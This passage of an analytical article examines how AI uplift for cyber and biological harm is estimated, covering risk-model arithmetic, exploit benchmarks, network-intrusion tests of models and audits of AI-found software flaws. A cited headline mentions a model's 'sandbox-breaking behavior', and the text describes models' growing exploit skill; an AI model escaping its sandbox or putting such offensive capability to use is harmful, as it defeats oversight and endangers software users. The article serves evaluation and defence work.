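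A gap of that size is not surprising when the factors are multiplied. If two quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 91% too low, or about a factor of eleven. The human figures aren't necessarily right, though. The experts differed widely on quantities. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline for no apparent reason, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

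Some of the simulated experts' results were also odd. For certain factors, they predicted less uplift from an AI model that could do a harder task than from one that could do only easier tasks. In two of the nine scenarios, the AI models of late 2025 appeared to reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools would hinder attackers, but Murray and colleagues also traced the result to the ranges, because the baseline often had a long upper tail that the simulated experts tended to replace with a narrow, symmetrical range.

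A change in the range alone can reverse the sign of an effect. The researchers calculate the mean of a quantity as the lowest value plus four times the most likely value plus the highest value, all divided by six. In an invented example, the baseline range is 10 to 120 and the most likely value is 20, so the mean is 35. If an estimator raises the most likely value to 25 but narrows the range to between 15 and 35, the mean falls to 25, even though the estimator thinks the quantity has gone up.

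The paper divides the uplift between its four factors using a logarithmic scale, on which multiplied factors add. In the conjecture example, help with finding multiplies the chance of success by five and help with checking multiplies it by four, whichever comes first, so finding would get 54% of the credit and checking 46%. This method compares proportional changes consistently, but it doesn't show how many of the 38 percentage points either kind of help would have produced alone. Even on this scale, no factor was the main source of uplift across the nine scenarios.

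Murray and colleagues describe their results as "illustrative at this time", warn against reading them as forecasts, and recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could specify which ones they disagree with. The warning seems right, because eight of the nine scenarios rest on simulated judgement.

### Uneven uplift in biology

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to use the same method to derive minimum safety thresholds that all AI companies could share. Its proposed cybersecurity threshold would trigger stronger safeguards if a model could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, with a fixed computing budget, at a rate distinguishable from zero. For biology, the paper concludes that nobody can yet set such a threshold.

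Biological uplift has been described as "ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific". AI models had already reached the top of the scale on some written planning tests. On laboratory troubleshooting tests, they had passed the expert baseline and were still improving. But the measured uplift across the whole process was low and uncertain. In Anthropic's small trials, it rose from one model to the next and then fell back.

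When the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, a large gain at one stage can produce only a small gain overall. Mathematicians who were certain to find a proof would still succeed only 20% of the time if their chance of checking it stayed at 20%. An average score across the biological stages would hide this, because it would rise even if every improvement came at a stage that no longer limits the outcome.

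Anterola and colleagues give two reasons why a low probability at the weakest stage should not be too reassuring. First, some stages can be completed in more than one way, so the probability that one way works understates the chance of getting through. If the mathematicians had two independent ways to check a proof, each with a 0.2 chance of working, their overall chance would be 0.36. Second, laboratory automation and biological design tools may be lowering barriers that used to be physical. The paper treats the present bottlenecks as something to monitor. Its proposed biological threshold would count uplift at those bottlenecks and ignore further gains on tests that models have already mastered. Nobody has yet produced the stage-by-stage estimates that such a threshold needs.

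Cyber analysts can compare their estimates with breach reports and test ranges, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there are no observed frequencies to check estimates against. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) added that biological data are uncertain, that results vary between environments, and that the role of tacit knowledge makes improvements hard to quantify. These problems make it hard to set a credible baseline.

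### What an evaluation should report

Since the same help can be worth a lot or almost nothing, depending on what else a person has, a score for the AI model alone says little about uplift. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, lists six things that an evaluation of a dangerous capability should measure:

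1. the harmful outcome, and the threshold at which it becomes feasible;
2. the actor, and the resources that actor already has;
3. the bottleneck that the model eases or eliminates;
4. any gain in speed, scale, reliability or secrecy, and any drop in the expertise needed;
5. the work that people still have to do, and the physical limits that still apply;
6. any benefit that defenders could get from the same capability.

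CSIS explains the list with a picture of a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which an outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. The rungs are the actor's money, skills, equipment and access, and AI can supply some of the missing ones. A state or a well-equipped laboratory starts much higher up than a novice, so with help from the same model it may reach the gate while the novice remains far below.

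The third and fifth items on the list are therefore much more useful together than apart. A finding that the model removes one bottleneck is worrying if no other obstacles remain, but fairly minor if three do.

The list refers to "the bottleneck" as if there were only one. But a model may make two steps slightly easier, and neither change looks important in isolation. An evaluator who tested the mathematicians with each kind of help separately would report gains of 6 and 8 percentage points and miss the 38-point gain from both together.

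### What the estimates can support

Flood modelers can check their predictions against flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk has no equivalent, because the catastrophes have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. Common databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI played a part. The baseline, attacks made without AI, is also getting harder to observe as attackers build AI into their ordinary work.

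Estimators fill the gap with judgement, some of it simulated. Jackson and colleagues describe simulated judgement as circular, because AI systems are estimating what systems of the same kind can do. Agreement between human and simulated experts is of limited help, because both may be wrong in the same direction.

These problems affect even cyber offence, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a study of simulated expert panels, counts among the most developed areas of AI risk modelling. Anterola and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities from the ransomware scenario and got a success probability of about 0.08. On the 32-step test range, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six attempts out of ten, about seven times the rate that product implies. This isn't a clean test of the method, because the two figures describe different attacks and a test range is easier to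 score than a real intrusion. But small errors accumulate when many estimates are multiplied. If ten step estimates were each 20% too low, their product would be about nine times too low. A direct measurement of the whole chain, where one is possible, deserves more weight than the product.

The indicators also become outdated quickly. When the SaferAI researchers ran their simulations in October 2025, the best model they considered solved 55% of Cybench. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had to exclude the benchmark because leading models were solving about 93% of it and their scores no longer distinguished them.

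Some conclusions hold despite these difficulties. Anterola and colleagues estimate that open public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in damage, using their own guesses for most of the inputs. The figure scales with an estimate of total cybercrime damage that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even at the bottom of that range, the extra damage would be about $14 billion, well above the $1 billion they use as a reference point for catastrophic harm. The other inputs would have to overstate the damage by a further factor of more than ten to bring it below $1 billion. Their estimate for vetted access is much closer to $1 billion, so whether it falls above or below depends on their guesses.

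Jackson and colleagues similarly note that two risk models may give very different estimates of annual damage but still rank two safeguards in the same order, which may be enough for a decision. They also note that a risk model covering only some of the possible scenarios tends to give a lower bound on the risk. That can help set priorities, but it can't establish that a system is safe.

Numerical predictions do have the advantage of being easier to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none follows, the modelers have to explain why, whereas a prediction of "significant" uplift is much harder to refute. Murray and colleagues propose registering predictions before uplift trials begin and then comparing them with the results.

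Such trials could test the joint effect of a model's help far more easily than they could divide it between steps. In the conjecture example, about 20 teams in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference between no help and both kinds of help. Finding out which kind helps more on its own would take about 3,200 teams in each group by the usual statistical standards, because the trial would have to distinguish a success rate of 10% from one of 8%.

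## Whether models that find software flaws can also exploit them

The steps are much easier to separate when a model works alone than in a trial with human teams, because the evaluator can give the model a flaw that someone else found to test exploitation, or ask it only to report flaws to test search. Researchers have run many tests of both kinds since 2025, but these measure what a model can do unaided, not the uplift it gives people.

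BountyBench (2025), created mostly at Stanford University, is one of the two benchmarks behind the SaferAI estimates. It scored agents separately on detecting flaws, exploiting flaws that came with a description, and patching flaws. With up to three attempts per task, the best agents detected 12.5% of the flaws, exploited 67.5% and patched 90%. Finding flaws was therefore much harder than exploiting them. Many of these flaws were in web applications, where an attacker with a good description of a flaw may need little else. Getting from a crash to control of the program takes far more work in a web browser, and a browser test in early 2026 gave the opposite result.

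### Firefox in March and April 2026

By late 2025, one of Anthropic's models had solved nearly every task in CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe a harder test in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*. They first asked a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find known flaws in old versions of Firefox. It found a high percentage, but its training data might have included some of them. They then had it search the current version, where any flaw it found had to be new. In two weeks the model found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla classed 14 as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025.

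Next, the researchers gave the model the flaws it had reported and asked for exploits that could read and write a file on the target computer. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two exploits. Both worked only in a test environment that lacked some of Firefox's protections, most importantly the sandbox, which limits the damage from a flaw in one part of the browser. Firefox's normal layers of defence would have stopped both.

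Anthropic judged from these results that its best public model was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Ben Asher and colleagues added that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one, and that the gap gave defenders the advantage while it lasted.

The two results can't be compared directly, however, because the exploits came from a known set of flaws, while nobody knows how many flaws Firefox contained. If it contained 2,000, the model found about 1% of them, which is roughly its success rate at exploits. Comparison with people is stronger evidence of a gap between finding flaws and exploiting them. For any human team, finding 22 new vulnerabilities in one of the world's most carefully tested programs within two weeks would be impressive, but writing two crude exploits that the full browser would have blocked would not.

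The gap between finding flaws and exploiting them closed within weeks, at least for one model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the same exploit test, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, the test had 50 known flaws and allowed five attempts at each, so the model produced working exploits in 72.4% of 250 attempts. Every attempt began with a crash that someone had already found. Anthropic designed and ran the test, again without the sandbox and other protections.

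Those conditions applied to both models, so they don't explain a rise from 2 successes to 181. But they limit what the 72.4% implies about attacks on ordinary users, whose browsers have the protections missing from the test. The percentage is also a share of attempts, so it doesn't show how many different flaws the model could exploit.

Another of Anthropic's internal tests covers both search and exploitation. The company runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects, once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points. It grades the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, one at the third and none higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a handful at the third and fourth, and ten at the top, all in fully patched software. On this test,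 too, the newer model improved more at exploitation than at search.

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to exploit software flaws. They attribute its skill at this to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, and say the same improvements make it better at repairing flaws. If they are right, a developer can't easily avoid this skill by leaving exploitation out of the training.

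They also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious vulnerability overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This suggests large uplift for people without the relevant skills, but measuring it would require counting the failed attempts and having a comparison group.

### Tests that begin with a known flaw

Anthropic had found no public exploit benchmark hard enough to measure Mythos Preview properly. Two appeared over the following month, and Cheng and colleagues reported the model's results on both in May.

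Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built ExploitBench. Its first set of tasks uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. The model receives an unpatched version of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, so it doesn't have to search for the flaw. V8's own sandbox stays on. A program, not a person or a model, then checks for 16 capabilities, grouped into five tiers. At the top tier, an attacker can run any code in the whole V8 process, which in a browser is like taking over one tab.

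Anthropic ran the Claude models and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. All the models could trigger the flaws. Only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress towards an exploit inside the sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get out of it. Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it with the standard set-up, although one used proprietary tools to reach it on two flaws.

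A pass-or-fail test would have missed some of this progress. Opus 4.6 and its predecessors would all have scored zero, even though Opus 4.6 got further than the earlier models. Someone watching only the final score would have had no warning before it jumped to about half.

The 21 flaws are those on which the model succeeded at least once in six attempts, three in each of two versions of the test. If all the flaws were equally hard, an 11% chance of success per attempt would produce about that total. For an attacker who can practise on a private copy, one success in six attempts is nearly as good as six. But the attacker may get only one chance against a real target, so the finished exploit has to be reliable.

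In at least one case, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time for a flaw whose publicly known exploits depended on chance. Lee had privately discussed the plan it used with another exploit developer, but they had quickly dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that no public information was available on the technique. One researcher the Ptaceks consulted had expected agents to produce variations on documented methods, and this case is a single counterexample.

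ExploitGym covers many more kinds of software. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions built it from 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and various open-source projects. Security researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contributed. The model receives a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to gain an ability that the software should block. In the main version of the test, the software's optional protections are off.

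Anthropic ran the trials of its own two models. Mythos Preview exploited the flaw the evaluators had supplied in 157 tasks, or 17%, while Opus 4.6 did so in 15, or about 2%. Including break-ins through a different flaw raises the totals to 226 for Mythos Preview and 36 for Opus 4.6. The lower totals measure the ability to exploit a flaw separately from the ability to find one, but they understate what an attacker would gain from the model, because an attacker can use any flaw that works.

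Later in the year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored higher on both benchmarks, with 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to OpenAI figures cited in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. According to the security company MindFort, the 100% was on 20 high-severity flaws in released versions of Chrome, so it isn't directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 21 out of 41. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% when OpenAI tested it on a new version of ExploitBench made from flaws of the previous three months.

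The score may have dropped from 100% to 39% because the model had learned about the older flaws in training, or because the newer flaws are harder to exploit. These results don't show which explanation is right. Either way, 39% is the better guide to how the model would do with a flaw that has just become known.

### Recently patched flaws

When a company repairs a flaw, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program to find where the flaw was. Computers that haven't installed the update remain open to attack. An attacker who works this way has to do almost no searching, because the company has already found the flaw.

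Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how well Anthropic's models could use such patches. They write that exploit development had been the step in these attacks most limited by scarce expertise. They chose 18 recent patches to Firefox and 21 to the core of Windows, and turned off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models. For Firefox, the models attacked the component that runs web-page programs, separated from the rest of the browser. For Windows, they attacked a complete system without access to its source code and had to get past its built-in protections. The models had no internet access in either test.

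The study is the clearest public comparison of proofs of concept and exploits because the researchers scored them separately. Claude Opus 4.8 was the best public model in the study.

| Software | Model | Patches | Proofs of concept | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Opus 4.8 | 18 | 11 | 2 |
| Firefox | Mythos Preview | 18 | 14 | 8 |
| Windows | Opus 4.8 | 21 | 15 | 0 |
| Windows | Mythos Preview | 21 | 18 | 8 |

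Mythos Preview produced only three more proofs of concept than Opus 4.8 on each set, but six more exploits on Firefox and eight more on Windows. So a model can reach most flaws but exploit almost none of them. Opus 4.8 came closer to exploiting the Windows flaws than its score of zero suggests, because in several attempts it built some of the components of an exploit but couldn't combine them.

Mythos Preview was also more consistent than Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6. Xiao and colleagues gave each model 50 attempts at each of the 18 Firefox patches. Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept on all 50 attempts for seven of the patches, while the other two models each did so for only one.

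Exploits still cost far more than proofs of concept. On Windows, Mythos Preview's 18 proofs of concept cost about $2,200 in total, or $120 each, while its eight exploits cost $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each, about 16 times as much. In March, Anthropic had put the cost of exploits at around ten times the cost of finding flaws. Opus 4.6's two crude exploits had also cost about $2,000 each, but for that price Mythos Preview took full control of a Windows system with its protections in place. The targets are too different to give an exact rate of improvement.

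The study comes closest to estimating uplift when it compares how long the model and attackers took to exploit flaws. Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* summed up the change as hours instead of weeks. The comparison is rough, since attackers may have taken a month only because they were busy with other flaws, and Mandiant's flaws were not the ones in the test.

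The time saved matters because updates reach users slowly. The Firefox patches in the study were public for a median of 19 days before they were released to users, and Firefox is quick by industry standards. Xiao and colleagues note that an attacker with a working exploit would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws. Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those 14. A proof of concept doesn't contradict such a rating, but the model also built a full exploit for a flaw in the "unlikely" group. Xiao and colleagues point out that Microsoft designed the ratings around what human researchers can do.

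### Tests of finding

Search is harder to score than exploitation because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a large program. In June 2026, Epoch AI observed that leading models had already largely mastered every existing benchmark for finding flaws in source code. It considered it unclear how much Mythos Preview had improved flaw-finding in practice. The number of published vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations had jumped when the model came out, but that count also depends on how hard people look, and organisations with a new tool may well have looked harder.

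Counting only the run that found a flaw understates the cost of search. Carlini and colleagues describe a thousand runs over one operating system that cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. The average cost per finding was a few hundred dollars, still well below the $2,000 for a Windows exploit.

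An evaluator without such a list can test how many already public flaws a model finds again. Anthropic did this in CVE Rediscovery, which has 1,829 published vulnerabilities. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, November 2026) reports Anthropic's results, in which Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the flaws and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%.

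In a rediscovery test, a model may remember a published flaw from its training, the same problem that Ben Asher and colleagues had with old versions of Firefox. The test also covers only known flaws, so it can't measure whether a model finds flaws that everyone else has missed. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos found had been missed by every other leading model the firm tried. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler flaws in Firefox, but that Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures. These accounts are better evidence that a model can find new flaws than a score on old ones, though Anthropic selected the testimonials. How many reported flaws are real is a separate question.

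The models in these tests differ less at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 5.5 rediscovered nine flaws for every ten that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered, and in June Opus 4.8 reached nearly as many flaws as Mythos Preview but exploited far fewer. Axios reported in June that some open-source models were already finding flaws at a level similar to Mythos Preview's. If so, someone with access to those models would have gained more from Mythos Preview's exploit writing than from its search. That comparison may already be out of date, because newer public models may have caught up on exploits too.

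### Finding and exploiting together

An attacker must find an unknown flaw before exploiting it, so some evaluators test both steps as one task. Anthropic and outside researchers built such a benchmark using smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money. Cheng and colleagues ran an updated version with 12 contracts whose exploits became public after the models' training data ended. Each model had to find a flaw in each contract and steal the money in a simulation. Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed on all 12 within eight attempts per contract. It took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next best model. The dollar total can exaggerate differences in skill, because one contract that holds a lot of money may outweigh several that hold little.

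The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has run the hardest public test of the whole process. It spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute had planted a weak route in its earlier simulations for models to find. Zero Energy has no planted route, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so a model has to find a way through as well as use it.

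The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. All three OpenAI models had their cyber safeguards off. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429.

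Twelve successes out of twelve make it unlikely that the true success rate on this network is below about 78%. But every run used the same network, so the result is much weaker evidence about other networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes further conditions of the test. Zero Energy had automatic security controls, but no staff watching for and responding to intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through. A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended. They had no passwords, but began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold.

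The absence of defenders may matter most. The outside evaluator Irregular had tested GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol in September. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on individual tasks rose from 85% with Sol to 100% with Astra in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, but only from 51% to 52% in evading detection. These scores are consistent with Heelan's suggestion that an agent's advantage would shrink inside a live network. Irregular also found that Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. This need not conflict with the institute's result, because the two tests used different targets and Zero Energy gave the models a head start.

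GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is surprising given its high scores on Irregular's individual tasks. One explanation is that the chance of failure accumulates over a long attack. A model that succeeded at each step 85% of the time would complete an attack of 20 independent steps only 4% of the time. At 99% per step, it would succeed 82% of the time. So a modest improvement on individual tasks can turn near-certain failure into regular success. The institute also acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions.

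The institute observed both Astra models doing original security research. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier simulations. The models were repeating the loop of proposing, checking and revising across a whole network. They moved back and forth between finding flaws and exploiting them, so the result can't show how much each contributed to their success.

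For the same reason, the test fits OpenAI's "Critical" threshold better than it fits a threshold for one skill. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The institute says its results support the rating, particularly on the second route.

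The institute plans to test two starting points in the next version of Zero Energy, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. If models do nearly as well from outside, the accidental head start mattered little, but if they do much worse, breaking in is still a serious obstacle, even for a model that can reliably take over the rest of the network.

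## How many reported software flaws survive checking

ExploitBench and similar tests start from confirmed flaws, but a search of real software produces candidates that people still have to check. Anthropic publishes running totals of this work. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, it gave about fifty organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to secure their own software. Anthropic also uses its models to scan open-source software.

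### From candidates to repairs

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that, by 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical in severity.

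Both percentages are shares of the 1,752 assessed findings. They don't cover the other 4,450 findings that the model rated high or critical, or the 16,817 it rated lower. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings rated high or critical and projected that it had already found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. This assumes that reviewers will confirm the remaining findings as high or critical at the same rate as those already assessed.

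Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, got a much lower figure from the same data in *Vulnerability Finding*, on the Shostack + Friends blog. He divided the 3,900 by all 23,019 candidates and called the result a true positive rate of about 17%. He warned that people scanning their own code would have to sort through six findings for each one they fix.

An expert examined some of the findings that the model rated as serious, and 90.6% of those proved real. The 17% is the projected number of serious flaws as a share of everything the model reported, so it counts every medium or low candidate as a failure, even though a minor flaw can be real. That figure would suit a maintainer who cared only about serious flaws and had to read the whole list. A maintainer who read only the reports rated high or critical could expect about 62% of them to be serious.

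Neither figure is the share of all 23,019 candidates that were real. On these counts alone, that share could be anywhere from 7%, if every unassessed candidate was false, to 99%, if all of them were real.

Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) gives newer totals, which include findings from other Claude models.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | – |
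| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Judged real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of those reported |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of those reported |

The outside firms reviewed only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports before they went to maintainers. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them, and warns that these may include false positives. The rise from 90.6% to 94.2% isn't clear evidence of improvement, because the later figure covers findings of every severity. The firms prioritize serious findings, so the ones they have reviewed are not a random sample of the candidates.

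The definition of "real" is also broad. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the true positive rate includes duplicates and findings that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because outsiders can't normally reach the faulty code. Neither helps a maintainer much. An attacker also has little use for a flaw in unreachable code, but can still benefit from a duplicate if nobody has fixed the flaw yet.

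Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure than the true positive rate. As of May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws Anthropic had reported. Patching such a flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The low count therefore reflects the volunteers' capacity as well as the model's accuracy.

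Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in software security is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, rather than finding them. That conclusion is about defence, and an attacker doesn't have to write a careful report, avoid duplicates or design a repair that breaks nothing else. An attacker may also need only one usable flaw. The long queue of unreviewed findings is therefore weak evidence that checking would hold an attacker back.

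### Withdrawn entries and undisclosed data

Anthropic also publishes a ledger with an entry for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined it around the start of September for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. Of 2,736 entries, Garrity counted 202 as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and 2 as duplicates. Because the withdrawn and duplicate entries outnumbered the fixed ones, Garrity questioned the true positive rate, which was 91.4% at the time.

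The comparison with fixed entries is not very informative, because maintainers need time to fix flaws. By Anthropic's definition, a withdrawal can mean that a finding was false, but it can also mean that the finding repeated a known issue or that editing its details created a new entry. Even if all 245 withdrawn findings were false, they would make up only 9% of the ledger. If 9% of the findings the firms accepted were also false, the true positive rate would fall from 91.4% to about 83%.

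Garrity had better grounds for doubting the bookkeeping. The dashboard listed 421 findings as patched when the ledger showed only 202. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, after discovering that many of its findings were duplicates of each other.

Garrity's comparison of severity ratings matters more for estimates of risk. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The outside firms were in between, and in May had agreed with the model's high or critical rating for 69% of the flaws they judged real. Maintainers know best how people use their software, but they may also prefer not to announce a critical flaw in it. Even so, a count of real flaws that the model rated serious overstates what an attacker would gain from them.

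In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, written with David Lie in April, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that nobody outside Anthropic knew how often the model flagged sound code. At that point Anthropic had reported only that contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases. In June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier called the data "fishy" and complained that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it while almost none of the flaws had patches.

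Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. By convention, finders wait 90 days before publishing, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The ledger partly answers Schneier because each entry has a digital fingerprint of the finding, so anyone can check that Anthropic has not altered the details when it publishes them. But in November the ledger had 7,349 entries, fewer than a fifth of the number of candidates, and outsiders can't tell from a fingerprint whether the flaw is real.

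Anthropic could show how common false alarms are without publicly revealing any flaws. If outside firms reviewed 400 candidates chosen at random from the whole list, they could estimate the share that are real to within about five percentage points. Schneier and Lie similarly asked for independent audits and mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures.

### What happened at curl

Maintainers can also check the claims against their own code. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, describes one such check in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Curl is a program for transferring data, with more than twenty billion installations. In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned its 178,000 lines of code and sent a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others described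 behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing.

Chance alone does not explain this result. If each finding had an independent 90.6% chance of being real, the probability of at most one real vulnerability in five would be less than one in two thousand. But curl is unusual because other AI tools had already led to between two and three hundred fixes over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone. With fewer real flaws left, false alarms make up a larger share of the reports, as with the thousand proofs. The curl report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with barely any false positives.

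A second, larger batch shows how much depends on the definition of success. On 5 November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of which it had rated low. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability (all low severity) | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

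The last report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Still, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, while only 11% identified a vulnerability. Someone could cite either percentage as the scanner's accuracy. The gap is partly due to curl's recent decision to raise its standard for calling something a low-severity vulnerability. But ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with only about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in the year. Stenberg considered the reports high quality but said they labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily, and noted that human reporters have trouble with the same distinction.

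An attacker would have gained almost nothing from that batch. But the same scanner had already helped an Anthropic researcher find what Stenberg called one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. He rated its severity high rather than critical because an attack would need many conditions to hold at once. A count of findings treats that flaw the same as each trivial one, although it matters more than all of them together.

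Stenberg doesn't think maintainers can ignore AI reports. Invented and worthless ones had almost disappeared since the spring. Instead, the team had received hundreds of reports in a few months, all written with some AI help and most of them accurate. They were also very long, and the key maintainers were close to exhaustion. In late October, curl began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people could help, even though this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws. Stenberg was also considering whether to stay in Anthropic's scanning programme if its findings remained so trivial.

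### Why the reports improved

Engineers at Mozilla saw the same change and offered an explanation. Like curl's maintainers, they had considered AI reports a nuisance, because anyone could produce a plausible one in moments and refuting it took a long time. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes early experiments in which models only read the code. These showed some promise but produced too many false positives for wide use.

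Mistaken reports became much rarer once models could write and run tests, because a model could try to trigger a possible flaw and discard it if nothing happened. After Anthropic sent its first Firefox findings in February, Mozilla built its own system of this kind and found many unknown vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.6. It then switched to Mythos Preview, which was better at finding possible flaws, demonstrating them and explaining them. Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had identified. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

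Mozilla credits both better models and better methods, so its account doesn't show how much each contributed. It does support the view that search becomes much more useful when a program can do the first round of checking. People still had to remove duplicates, judge how serious each bug was and repair it, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

The 271 bugs include only those that Mozilla accepted and fixed, so they can't be used to calculate a true positive rate. Cloudflare, another of Anthropic's partners, came closer to reporting one. It found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its staff considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers.

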